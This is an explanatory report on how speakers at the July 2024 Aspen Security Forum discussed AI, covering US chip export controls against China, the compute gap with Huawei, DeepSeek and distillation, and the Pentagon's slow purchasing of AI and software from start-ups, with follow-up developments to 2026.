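# AI at the 2024 Aspen Security Forum: US–China competition, military use and election interference

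## The forum, its July 2024 programme and who spoke about AI

The Aspen Security Forum is a conference on national security and foreign policy held each July in Aspen, Colorado. Government officials, military officers, executives, academics and journalists meet for three and a half days of panels and on-stage interviews. At the fifteenth forum, from 16 to 19 July 2024, speakers discussed whether the United States could keep China from getting the chips needed for artificial intelligence (AI), why the Pentagon was slow to buy AI and autonomous weapons, and how much harm AI-generated propaganda might do in an election year.

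The forum has met annually since 2010, according to Aspen Public Radio's *Tune in for Special Broadcasts from the 2026 Aspen Security Forum* (2026). It is organised by the Aspen Strategy Group, the foreign-policy arm of the Aspen Institute, which describes itself as non-partisan. Joseph Nye, the Harvard political scientist who coined the term "soft power", founded the group with Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to Presidents Ford and George H. W. Bush. In 2024 Nye co-chaired it with Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Anja Manuel was, and still is, executive director of both the group and the forum. She and Rice share a consulting firm with Robert Gates, a former defense secretary who also spoke at the forum.

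Anyone can register for the livestream, but people who want to attend in person need a pass, and the group vets them first. More than 600 people attended in person in 2026, according to Aspen Security Forum's *The Weekly Leaf* (2026). Companies pay for much of the event. Twelve technology companies, counting the payments firm Mastercard, had someone on a panel that dealt with AI. Nine of them were sponsors, Mastercard through an affiliated centre, according to the list in the Aspen Institute's press release *Leaders from the United States and around the world address urgent national security...* (2024). The exceptions were Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. This overlap does not prove that anyone bought a seat. Still, all three companies on the panel about start-ups and the Pentagon were sponsors with something to sell to the Pentagon, which is relevant to judging their complaints about how it buys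 things.

### A crowded week

The forum opened three days after a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump at a campaign rally. Williams (2024) reports in *Aspen Security Forum gathers experts in global, domestic affairs for wide-ranging conversation* that Secret Service director Kimberly Cheatle and homeland security secretary Alejandro Mayorkas dropped out as speakers because of the briefings and investigations that followed. Mayorkas's department helps states protect their voting systems, so the discussion of elections did not include one of the officials most closely involved in the subject. The Republicans held their convention in Milwaukee that week, while Democrats and their donors were pressing President Biden to give up his candidacy. He did so on 21 July, two days after the forum closed.

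On the forum's last morning, a faulty update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world and grounded flights, including many out of Aspen. Secretary of State Antony Blinken told the audience that, as far as he knew, it was a glitch and not an attack.

AI was a secondary subject at the forum. Axios' newsletter *Future of Defense* (2024) led its account of the week with Russia and China. Its examples included anti-satellite weapons, disputed borders and stolen technology, but not AI.

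The organisers had given AI more prominence beforehand. In the welcome message that the Aspen Security Forum (2024) published in June, Manuel set out eight questions for the meeting, and two were about AI. One concerned AI-generated malicious content in elections, and the other was how to "jointly leverage the power of artificial intelligence in cyber defense and advanced weapons systems" while limiting "the risks of an AI arms race". These two aims conflict, since each side's advanced weapons give the other a reason to build more. Several panels discussed the first aim, but no session had the arms race as its subject.

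### The sessions that dealt with AI

Seven sessions bear on AI. The table gives the speakers' posts as of July 2024.

| Session | Date and time | Speakers | Moderator | Video and transcript on the forum's site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The China Challenge | 16 July, 5:10–5:55 pm | Alan Estevez, under secretary of commerce for industry and security; Eric Schmidt, chair of the Special Competitive Studies Project and former chief executive of Google; Stephen Biegun, senior vice president at Boeing and former deputy secretary of state; Anja Manuel | Demetri Sevastopulo, *Financial Times* | Yes |
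| Start Ups to the Rescue: The Next Gen Industrial Base | 17 July, 1:30–2:10 pm | Doug Beck, director, Defense Innovation Unit; Troy Demmer, co-founder and chief product officer, Gecko Robotics; Tara Murphy Dougherty, chief executive, Govini; Igor Jablokov, founder and chief executive, Pryon | Gordon Lubold, *The Wall Street Journal* | Yes |
| AI Security Breakfast | 18 July, 7:45–8:45 am | Heather Adkins, vice president and cybersecurity resilience officer, Google; Bruce Andrews, head of government affairs, Intel; Jason Clinton, chief information security officer, Anthropic; J.R. Rao, fellow and chief technology officer for security research, IBM | Leigh Palmer, Google Public Sector | No |
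| Resilience in the Face of Transformation | 18 July, 10:30–11:05 am | Christine Wormuth, secretary of the Army; Liz Martin, director for the Defense Department business, Amazon Web Services; Douglas Lute, BGR Group, former ambassador to NATO | Gordon Lubold | Yes |
| The Future of Military Power | 18 July, 11:30 am–noon | Chris Brose, chief strategy officer, Anduril; Mara Karlin, professor at Johns Hopkins and former assistant secretary of defense | Nick Schifrin, *PBS NewsHour* | Yes |
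| Securing Trust in the Global Digital Economy | 19 July, 10:25–11:05 am | Anne Neuberger, deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology; Kent Walker, president of global affairs, Google; Jon Huntsman Jr., vice-chair, Mastercard, former ambassador to China and Russia; Jeremy Fleming, former director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency | Steve Clemons, *The National Interest* | Yes |
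| Democratic Resilience in the Age of AI | 19 July, 12:20–12:50 pm | Condoleezza Rice; Teresa Hutson, corporate vice president, Microsoft; Anna Makanju, vice president of global affairs, OpenAI | Alex Ward, *Politico* | Yes |

Estevez ran the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, which require a government licence to send certain goods or technology abroad. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) is the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces. Of the smaller companies, Anduril makes drones and other autonomous systems, meaning vehicles and weapons that carry out some tasks without moment-to-moment human direction. Gecko builds robots that inspect ships and industrial plant, Govini sells software for analysing defence suppliers, and Pryon sells AI that answers questions from an organisation's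 own documents.

The forum posted videos and transcripts of the main-stage sessions but nothing from the breakfast or from the book talks held over lunch and drinks. The breakfast was the only session with "AI security" in its title and the only one with a speaker from Anthropic. It took place in a pavilion that Google had set up, before the day's main programme began.

The available transcripts vary in quality, and parts of them look like uncorrected speech-recognition output. In Blinken's interview, for instance, the Second Thomas Shoal, a reef where Chinese ships were blocking Philippine supply boats, appears as "second time Michelle".

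### Why AI depends on chips

The models at issue in these sessions, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, are very large mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, developers feed it text cut into small pieces (tokens), compute its prediction of the next piece, measure the error, and shift every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this over trillions of tokens. The result is a foundation model, which they can adapt to many tasks with much shorter rounds of training. The amount of calculation, or compute, is roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the scale of the larger Llama 3 model that Meta released in April 2024, therefore needs 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 6 × 10²⁴, operations. AI chips are processors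 that do this arithmetic in parallel. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, can perform about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at best, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. One A100 would need around 1,600 years to train the model, and ten thousand would need about two months. The chips must also exchange results constantly, so they need fast connections as well as raw speed. A developer limited to older chips can use more of them, but uses more electricity and loses time moving data around. Running a finished model for millions of users also takes large numbers of chips.

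Chips are much easier for a government to control than software or ideas because they are physical goods from a handful of manufacturers. The export controls that Estevez defended on the opening panel are based on this reasoning.

### What Sullivan and Blinken left out

The two most senior civilian officials on the programme said almost nothing about any of this. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had argued publicly for the chip controls since 2022. He was interviewed by Sevastopulo, who covers US–China relations for the *Financial Times* and had moderated The China Challenge three days earlier. Yet neither man mentions the controls in the transcript, Aspen Security Forum's *Fireside Chat with Jake Sullivan* (2024). Sevastopulo asked about Gaza, Ukraine, Chinese supplies to Russia's arms industry, Taiwan, the 2023 spy balloon and India. Sullivan said that foreign adversaries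 were again trying to influence an American election, but he did not connect this to AI.

AI came up once, near the end, in Sullivan's answer to a young State Department employee who asked about partnerships with Africa and South America. After talking about infrastructure and investment, he referred to the panel that had just left the stage and said the United States had an "enormous opportunity" to use AI and other advanced technology to solve problems and to give other countries tools they need. He then called for more development money. The text is the government's own, so bad transcription cannot explain why chips were not mentioned. The American Presidency Project archives the same interview as *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan in a Fireside Chat* (2024). The omission is little evidence of policy, because an interviewee mostly answers what the interviewer asks.

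Blinken did not mention AI in Aspen Security Forum's *Fireside Chat with Antony J. Blinken* (2024). He came closest when he described a new State Department bureau for cyber, digital policy and emerging technology, whose job is to help shape the rules for such technology, and when he wondered whether new technology might raise productivity enough to make up for ageing workforces. He also said that Taiwan makes 70% of the semiconductors the world relies on, which he gave as a reason to avoid a war. For the most advanced chips, the kind used to train AI, most estimates at the time put the island's share higher, at around 90%.

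So officials at least one rank lower made the administration's case on AI. Estevez covered exports, Neuberger covered cyber policy, and Wormuth and Beck covered military use.

### Who was missing

The agenda listed no Chinese officials and no one from a Chinese company, though China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had spoken at the forum in July 2023 and objected to the American chip restrictions. In 2024 the Americans discussed China's intentions, its chip industry and the risk of an arms race with it only with each other and their allies. Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador to Beijing, was also absent from the final programme, although the Aspen Institute had announced him as a speaker in June.

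Pat Gelsinger, then chief executive of Intel, was also on the June list but not the final one. Intel's Bruce Andrews did take part. Nobody came from Nvidia, the company with the most sales to lose from chip controls, or from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes Nvidia's chips. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which is responsible for getting AI into use across the department, had no speaker either.

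Seven serving Pentagon officials and officers appeared on the main stage in 2024, compared with none in 2025. The seven included Wormuth, Beck and General CQ Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

### The Pentagon's withdrawal

On 14 July 2025, the day before that year's forum began, the Defense Department under Pete Hegseth ordered its people not to go. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it did so because the forum's "values do not align with the values of the DoD", as Axios' *Pentagon abruptly withdraws from Aspen Security Forum* (2025) reported. Another spokesperson, Kingsley Wilson, accused the forum of promoting "the evil of globalism" and hatred of the president, and objected to its invitations to former officials whom Wilson blamed for failures at home and abroad. Several of the former officials on the programme had served in Trump's first administration, including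 former defense secretary Mark Esper.

The decision directly affected the discussion of AI. According to Defense News' *Pentagon yanks speakers from Aspen Security Forum, blasts its values* (2025), Beck was among those withdrawn, and the officials' planned topics included AI and national security and the use of commercial technology in war. The panels went ahead with companies that sell to the Pentagon but without its officials. Aspen Security Forum's *2025 Agenda* (2025) lists Anduril's Brose, another company executive and a Stanford researcher for the session on commercial technology, and Anthropic and OpenAI for the one on AI and national security. The Aspen Security Forum (2025) replied that it would miss the Pentagon and that "our invitations remain open".

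Some officials from the rest of the administration still took part. Adam Boehler, Trump's envoy for hostages, spoke in Aspen that same week. Aspen Security Forum's *The Weekly Leaf* (2025) describes an off-the-record session that Andy Baker, a deputy national security adviser, held at a smaller meeting in Washington in December 2025. Aspen Security Forum's *2026 ASF* (2026) reports that Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative and a member of Trump's cabinet, gave an interview in July 2026 on subjects including tariffs and export controls.

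The Pentagon did not return in 2026, and Aspen Security Forum's *2026 Agenda* (2026) lists no serving American officer or defense official. The closest is Robert Lighthizer, who chairs an outside advisory board to the department and spoke about trade. Ingber (2026), in *What’s not being said at the intelligence summit*, observed that many Trump officials had avoided the large security conferences since 2025. The forum did include former officials. Trey Whitworth, a vice admiral whom the Pentagon had pulled from the 2025 programme, had since retired, and he moderated a talk on a book about Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme. John Phelan, who was Navy secretary until Hegseth fired him in April, as Axios' *Pete Hegseth fires U.S. Navy Secretary John Phelan* (2026) reported, spoke for twenty minutes. The forum's newsletter reprinted an *Inside Defense* headline in which he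 called the Pentagon "risk averse" and "soul-sucking".

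## The China panel: chip export controls and who leads in AI

Demetri Sevastopulo opened The China Challenge on 16 July by reminding Eric Schmidt of a 2021 report from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt had chaired. The report judged China to be America's peer in many uses of AI and ahead in some. Schmidt was now more cheerful. "Overall we're in much better shape than I expected," he said, according to the transcript, Aspen Security Forum's *The China Challenge* (2024). He gave much of the credit to the chip controls, which his commission had recommended. Nobody on stage opposed them, though the panellists disagreed about their drawbacks and about what else the United States should do. Since then the United States has kept a very large lead in computing power, but its lead in AI models has stayed at a matter of months.

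### A few chips and the machines that make them

Alan Estevez explained the policy of strictly controlling a few technologies, which Jake Sullivan had called "small yard, high fence". Most chips could still go to China without a licence. The controls covered a handful of processors suited to training large language models and the equipment that can make such processors. Estevez thought the equipment was just as important, because China had the engineers and the money to make its own chips if it could get the machines.

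He was defending rules that BIS issued on 7 October 2022 and tightened on 17 October 2023. Under the 2022 rules, a chip needed a licence if it had a performance score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. BIS calculated the score by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. Nvidia's A100 scores 312 × 16 = 4,992 and has links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so the rules covered it. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for China, with slower links.

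The 2023 rules ended that option. They replaced the link test with one based on computing power, as the US manufacturers' association NAM explained in *Commerce Updates Chip-Export Restrictions*. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) gave China's military modernisation as the reason. *U.S. Commerce Department’s Bureau of Industry and Security Rule*, by the law firm Hughes Hubbard, noted that BIS also added more types of chip-making machine to the controls and refined its limits on what Americans may do for advanced Chinese chip factories.

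Schmidt called the decision to restrict chipmaking machines the "genius" of the strategy. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. He argued that export controls work only on things China cannot replicate, which rules out software and ordinary chips. He credited the policy to Trump and said Biden had affirmed it, which is only partly right. Trump's first administration pressed the Dutch to withhold ASML's best machines, but Biden's administration introduced the 2022 chip rules.

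Sevastopulo asked whether Huawei had already got round the controls. In 2023 it had launched a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip while Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary and Estevez's boss, was visiting China. Estevez answered that nobody should expect the controls to work like a dam, and that the chip was worse than the one in Huawei's 2019 phone. A comparison with 2020 would have been safer, because TSMC made Huawei's phone chips that year with a finer process than any Chinese factory had in 2023.

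He was more concerned about Huawei's Ascend 910B, "a decent AI chip" though not quite as good as an A100. He said Huawei was making it by "brute force". A factory without ASML's best machines can print fine circuits by exposing each layer several times on older machines, but this takes longer and spoils more chips. Brute force was only part of the explanation, because when the analysis firm TechInsights took a 910B apart in October 2024, it found a processor that TSMC had made, apparently for an intermediary. BIS responded in January 2025 with a rule requiring chip factories to check their customers more carefully.

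### What a slower chip costs

Schmidt estimated that American chips outperformed Chinese ones by a factor of two to three. He expected the factor to reach five once Nvidia's Blackwell chips arrived in volume in 2025, and ten after the next doubling. He said China could not reach the American level without "an enormous amount of capital".

A training run that needs 20,000 of the best American chips for 90 days takes 20,000 × 90 = 1.8 million chip-days. This is close to the scale of GPT-4, which took about 25,000 processors according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an analysis from CSIS, a Washington think tank. A country whose chips are five times slower needs 9 million chip-days, so it must use five times as many chips or wait five times as long. The table uses an assumed power draw of one kilowatt per chip, fast or slow, including cooling.

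| Speed of the country's chips | Chips needed to finish in 90 days | Power | Time with only 20,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the best | 20,000 | 20 MW | 90 days |
| 3 times slower | 60,000 | 60 MW | 270 days |
| 5 times slower | 100,000 | 100 MW | 450 days |
| 10 times slower | 200,000 | 200 MW | 900 days |

Electricity costs less than the chips. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the original run uses about $3.5 million of power and the tenfold version about $35 million. If the slower chips cost $15,000 each, the 180,000 extra ones cost $2.7 billion, although the owner can reuse them. The real penalty is higher than the table shows, because a larger cluster loses more time to communication and breakdowns. Software problems add to the penalty. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, describes the programming tools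 for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented, but concludes that developers can train models on the chips at extra cost.

China is well placed to supply the extra electricity. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe its huge expansion of power generation as a way to narrow the gap. The extra chips are harder to find. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, so a run with 200,000 of them would tie up more than an eighth of that year's output. One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packed beside the processor. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028.

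Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated how much power the buildings can use from satellite images of the cooling equipment, then worked out from Huawei's sales which chips probably fill them. Their estimate is about 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 910B chips. Together these have about as much computing power as 81,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's capital cost at $6.4 billion. If the 20,000 chips in the example were H100s, Horinger could in principle finish the run in 22 days. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has about 14 times Horinger's capacity and could do the same work in under two days. An American developer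 with that much compute will attempt a larger model or run many more experiments.

Schmidt's forecast of a tenfold gap between chips was somewhat high. By Cottier and Bye's figures, Nvidia's B300 is a little over three times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910C. Somala and Bye compare the B300 with the Ascend 950, Huawei's flagship for 2026, and get a factor of seven. But Schmidt left out the number of chips. Nvidia makes about four times as many as Huawei, so its total output of compute in 2026 is roughly 25 times Huawei's. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030.

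### Lost sales, research money and retaliation

Anja Manuel said there are two ways to win a race, to "hobble the other guy" or to run faster, and she thought Washington was neglecting the second. Congress had authorised about $175 billion for science in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 but had not provided much of it. She said the National Science Foundation "and their partners" had received something like $19 billion the year before, compared with $50 billion in China.

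The foundation's own budget for 2024 did fall short, at about $9 billion of the nearly $16 billion the act had authorised. Her comparison with China is weaker, because $50 billion is close to the Chinese central government's whole science and technology budget for 2024, while $19 billion covers only a few American agencies. Total US federal spending on research and development was nearer $200 billion.

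Sevastopulo then raised an objection he associated with Pat Gelsinger of Intel, that overly strict controls would cost American companies easy profits in China that would have funded research at home. Estevez admitted that he was "definitely impacting revenue" but said he had to protect "the long game", and that many of the affected companies were still doing well in China. Schmidt called the premise false because Nvidia had been the world's most valuable company the previous week. Nvidia had actually held that position for a few days in June.

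Manuel pointed out that the complaint came from the makers of chip equipment. Schmidt accepted this but replied that China's attempt to build its own equipment was holding the country back. Estevez had the better answer. The day after the panel, ASML reported that China had accounted for 49% of its sales of new machines in the second quarter, because Chinese factories were buying the older models they could still get. Despite the strong sales in 2024, Chinese toolmakers may eventually take that market.

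Estevez had been asking Japan, the Netherlands and other countries that make tools or key components to match the American rules, but they worried about Chinese retaliation. They believed the United States could absorb more of it than they could, and he thought they were "probably right". Yet in 2025 the United States itself gave way, letting Nvidia resume sales of a weaker AI chip to China after China cut exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* recounts that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented this as necessary to restart the rare-earth shipments.

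Stephen Biegun, whose employer Boeing sells airliners to China, made the fullest case against going further. He said companies can plan for higher wages or material costs but cannot put a price on an undefined risk, so many will leave China altogether rather than "de-risk". They need to know exactly what is restricted, and they need allied governments to adopt similar rules, or European, Japanese and Korean competitors will take the business. His larger concern was that with less trade, each country would have less to lose from aggression. He thought policymakers in Washington and Beijing who expect decoupling to give them more freedom of action were underestimating the danger. The rare-earth dispute partly supports him, since dependence did restrain the American government, but that is also an argument for decoupling.

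Manuel agreed that trade in food and consumer goods should continue, but expected the separation in technology to become "more extreme" whoever won the election. She said China was pulling away too, and cited Directive 79, a Chinese order nicknamed "Delete America" that requires state-owned companies to replace American technology.

She was more positive about diplomacy. Biden and Xi Jinping had met at Woodside, California, in November 2023 and restored military talks. They had also begun dialogues on AI and fentanyl, which "aren't progressing as well". By then the two governments had met once about AI, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions. Manuel suggested that White House officials could say more later in the week, but Sevastopulo did not ask Sullivan about the AI dialogue. The two governments held no second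 round before Biden left office, but in Lima in November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

### A lead of months

On the forum's last day, Alex Ward, moderating the panel on democratic resilience, overstated Schmidt's assessment, recalling him as having said that the American lead was widening and "perhaps somewhat unrecoverable". Condoleezza Rice then said of the Chinese, in Aspen Security Forum's *Democratic Resilience in the Age of AI* (2024), that "they can't do generative AI, because they've been denied the chip to do it". She expected them to catch up eventually, but thought the Communist Party's demand for ideological control over the models would slow them down. About an hour earlier, Kent Walker of Google had been much more cautious, saying in Aspen Security Forum's *Securing Trust in the Global Digital Economy* (2024)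 that the United States was ahead "by months, not years" and that China might lead in areas such as sensors.

Rice's claim was wrong when she made it. Schmidt himself had told the opening panel that Alibaba and ByteDance were training significant foundation models. His claim that only those two were doing so and that the start-ups were struggling was also mistaken. DeepSeek, a small company owned by a Chinese hedge fund, had released a model with 236 billion parameters in May 2024, two months before the forum.

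In December 2024, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips in under two months, or about 117,000 chip-days, roughly a fifteenth of the run in the example above. The company's widely quoted cost of $5.6 million covers only the rental value of the chips for that run, not the earlier research or the purchase of hardware. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step and came close to OpenAI's best public model of that type. DeepSeek's app rose to the top of Apple's American download chart, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

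DeepSeek's success disproved the idea that China could not make such models, but it is weaker evidence that the controls had failed. Nvidia designed the H800 to satisfy the 2022 rule, and the 2023 rules stopped its sale. According to SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek was still running its models mostly on Western hardware in 2025, and using Huawei chips delayed the training of its next model.

Domestic chips have since become more useful for training. Meituan, best known for food delivery, reported training a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. Other start-ups have also become serious developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.AI, formerly Zhipu, released a 750-billion-parameter model in November 2026 and is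 preparing a successor with about 3 trillion parameters.

Schmidt also predicted that China would not produce another unified global platform like TikTok, because it would build for its own market and the rest of the world would use something else. No Chinese AI app has reached TikTok's position. But DeepSeek, Alibaba and others publish their models' trained parameters, or weights, so anyone can download, adapt and run the models. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, published by Hugging Face, whose site hosts most such models, describes growing adoption of models that need little compute and raises the possibility of a global ecosystem centred on China. Schmidt was thinking of a service with one owner and did not account for Chinese models spreading this way.

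Walker's estimate has held up best. More than two years later, Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, which would be a wider gap than before.

Anna Makanju of OpenAI attributed part of the American lead to immigration. She said that China produces by far the most AI researchers and that half of them work in the United States. Her claim is broadly right, but half looks too high. The think tank MacroPolo, which identified leading researchers by their papers at a major conference in 2022, found that 47% had taken their first degree in China. This group made up 38% of the leading researchers at American institutions, which employed 42% of all leading researchers. Those figures imply that about a third of the Chinese-educated group worked in the United States. She is still right that a country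 this dependent on foreign talent loses some of its lead if it makes visas harder to get.

### How Chinese developers kept up

Models can be only months apart despite a 25-fold gap in chip output. The first company to build a new kind of model pays for many failed experiments, while later companies can copy what worked. Better methods also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. In addition, Chinese developers used American technology in ways that the 2022 and 2023 rules did not stop.

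One was smuggling, which Schmidt alluded to when he spoke of chips that China had "stolen". The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. Prosecutors in Texas later described a single network that had exported or tried to export $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Estevez told the audience that his budget had been flat since 2010. He wanted another $75 million a year, plus $100 million for its computer system, which was so old that he could not simply search it for past licences.

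Renting was easier. A Chinese company could pay for time on Nvidia chips in Malaysia or Singapore without importing anything.

Chinese developers also used distillation, which means training a model to reproduce the answers of a stronger one. They send large numbers of questions to an American model and train their own on the responses, which saves much of the work of discovering how to get good answers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents and found the methods growing more sophisticated, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Distillation weakens the case for relying on chip controls alone, because Chinese developers get part of the benefit of American compute through the model's answers. They still need compute of their own to train and run the new model.

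### The rules after 2024

In January 2025, the Biden administration made a last attempt at a comprehensive system with its AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted every country into tiers for licensing AI chips and put controls on some model weights. After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

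Trump then loosened the policy that Estevez had defended. In December 2025, after a summit with Xi, he announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip than the A100. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. BIS now individually reviewed export applications it had presumed it would refuse, provided the chip scored below 21,000 on the scale where the 2022 threshold was 4,800. Sellers had to show that the exports would not delay deliveries to American customers, limit shipments to China to half the American volume, and send samples to an independent laboratory. Estevez had warned of AI inside China's "military complex", but his successor, Jeffrey Kessler, argued in a BIS statement that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

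The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The actual trade was much smaller, mainly because Beijing restricted it to protect Chinese chipmakers. ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August under Chinese import licences (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why. About 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval. Manuel's prediction of further separation was therefore largely right, though by 2026 China was causing much of it.

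A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 targets Chinese companies' renting of advanced chips. Exporters now need a licence to supply such chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million points on BIS's performance scale, which is only about 760 H200s. Because BIS considers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand a smuggling risk, the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to those countries, with an exception for American companies.

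OpenAI and Anthropic were getting better at blocking distillation. The Business Times' sources said these safeguards had helped to delay Z.AI's 3-trillion-parameter model, and the rental rule could push it into 2027. Moonshot, another Chinese start-up, usually releases a major model every six months, but it expects to need a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

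## Military AI: why the Pentagon was slow to buy it and what speakers proposed

American companies were ahead in AI, but the Pentagon was slow to buy from the newer ones. On 17 July, the forum's second day, Gordon Lubold of *The Wall Street Journal* asked three of these newer companies and the director of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) why. He began by quoting a new study in which the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon, wrote that the department's "incentive structures are broken". In the transcript, Aspen Security Forum's *Start Ups to the Rescue* (2024), the companies largely agree that the Pentagon has become better at giving out first contracts, and complain mainly about what happens after them.

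### From prototype to production

A new supplier often starts with DIU, which publishes a problem, such as stopping small drones, and receives short pitches from companies. DIU picks the best and pays for a prototype under an "other transaction" agreement, which is exempt from most federal purchasing rules. Small companies can also apply to a federal research programme for small businesses, which is how Gecko Robotics got its first government contract.

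If the prototype works, the law allows the Pentagon to award a production contract without a new competition. But the Defense Innovation Unit does not equip whole armies, so the company now needs an Army, Navy or Air Force programme office with a formal requirement for the product and money in its budget, and a contracting officer who will sign. The services plan their budgets about two years ahead, so a product that passes its tests in 2024 may have no funding until 2026. Companies have to pay their engineers in the meantime, and many give up.

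Troy Demmer of Gecko said the company had got stuck at this stage. One of the Navy's fleets had adopted its inspection robots, and the time needed to get data for planning repairs had fallen to days. A three-star admiral was "bang[ing] on the table" for more. But the Navy's existing contracts did not suit a product sold at a fixed price, and when Gecko tried other routes, there was no programme manager to handle the purchase.

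Tara Murphy Dougherty of Govini said defence start-ups had raised more than $55 billion of venture capital in a few years but were winning only about 1% of government contracts, a share that was not growing. She said investors wanted returns of 25 to 30% a year. At 25%, $55 billion would have to grow to about $168 billion in five years. One per cent of the Pentagon's contract spending was then only about $4.6 billion a year, although many of these companies also had commercial customers.

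She feared that investors were losing patience, since annual investment had fallen for two years. Doug Beck, DIU's director, was less worried because investment was falling faster in most other sectors, but he agreed that the 1% was a problem. He was right about the investors, as Anduril alone raised $1.5 billion the following month and another $2.5 billion in June 2025.

### The Army's billion-dollar software contract

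Murphy Dougherty's main example was a billion-dollar, ten-year software contract that the Army was planning. She said the whole contract would be cost-plus, meaning the Army would repay the supplier's costs and add a fee. She said no company backed by venture capital could bid, because such companies sell at a firm fixed price.

Suppose a company has spent $40 million of its investors' money on a program and sells it for $5 million a year. If ten engineers costing $300,000 each adapt it for the Army under a cost-plus contract with a 10% fee, the company receives $3.3 million. The contract does not reimburse most of the $40 million. The company also needs a government-approved accounting system to track its engineers' hours. In DefenseScoop's *Army continues refinement of software acquisition plans after industry criticism*, executives described such systems as slow and expensive to set up.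 Bidding therefore made little commercial sense, though "can't bid" was an exaggeration.

Lubold put the complaint to Army Secretary Christine Wormuth the next morning. She replied, in Aspen Security Forum's *Resilience in the Face of Transformation* (2024), that cost-plus contracts suit work with high technical risk or unclear requirements, and that large software projects often have both. This is a reasonable argument for custom software but a poor one for software that already exists. If soldiers ask for changes to a custom program every few weeks, nobody can predict its final cost, and a supplier with a fixed price will either pad the price or resist the changes.

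The Army soon adopted roughly this distinction. The U.S. Army's *Request for Information* (2024) promises a mix of cost-plus, fixed-price and hourly contracts. It suggests a fixed price for an existing tool that needs no changes, cost-plus for software built from scratch, and a choice for cases in between. The notice's posting history suggests this update appeared on 18 July, the day Wormuth spoke. The Army had been collecting comments from industry since May, so Murphy Dougherty's remarks on stage are unlikely to have caused the change.

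In August the Army raised the contract's maximum value from about $1 billion to $10 billion, according to MeriTalk's *Army unveils expanded $10 billion software contract plan*. The Army would have chosen a pool of suppliers to compete for individual projects. Doug Bush, the Army's head of acquisition, still had little sympathy for the critics, saying "Don't bid, others will" in September.

The Army published three drafts, put the contract on hold in February 2025 and cancelled it on 27 March, before anyone could bid. Washington Technology's *Army nixes planned $10B agile software development contract* (2025) linked the pause to a review of the Army's acquisition strategy.

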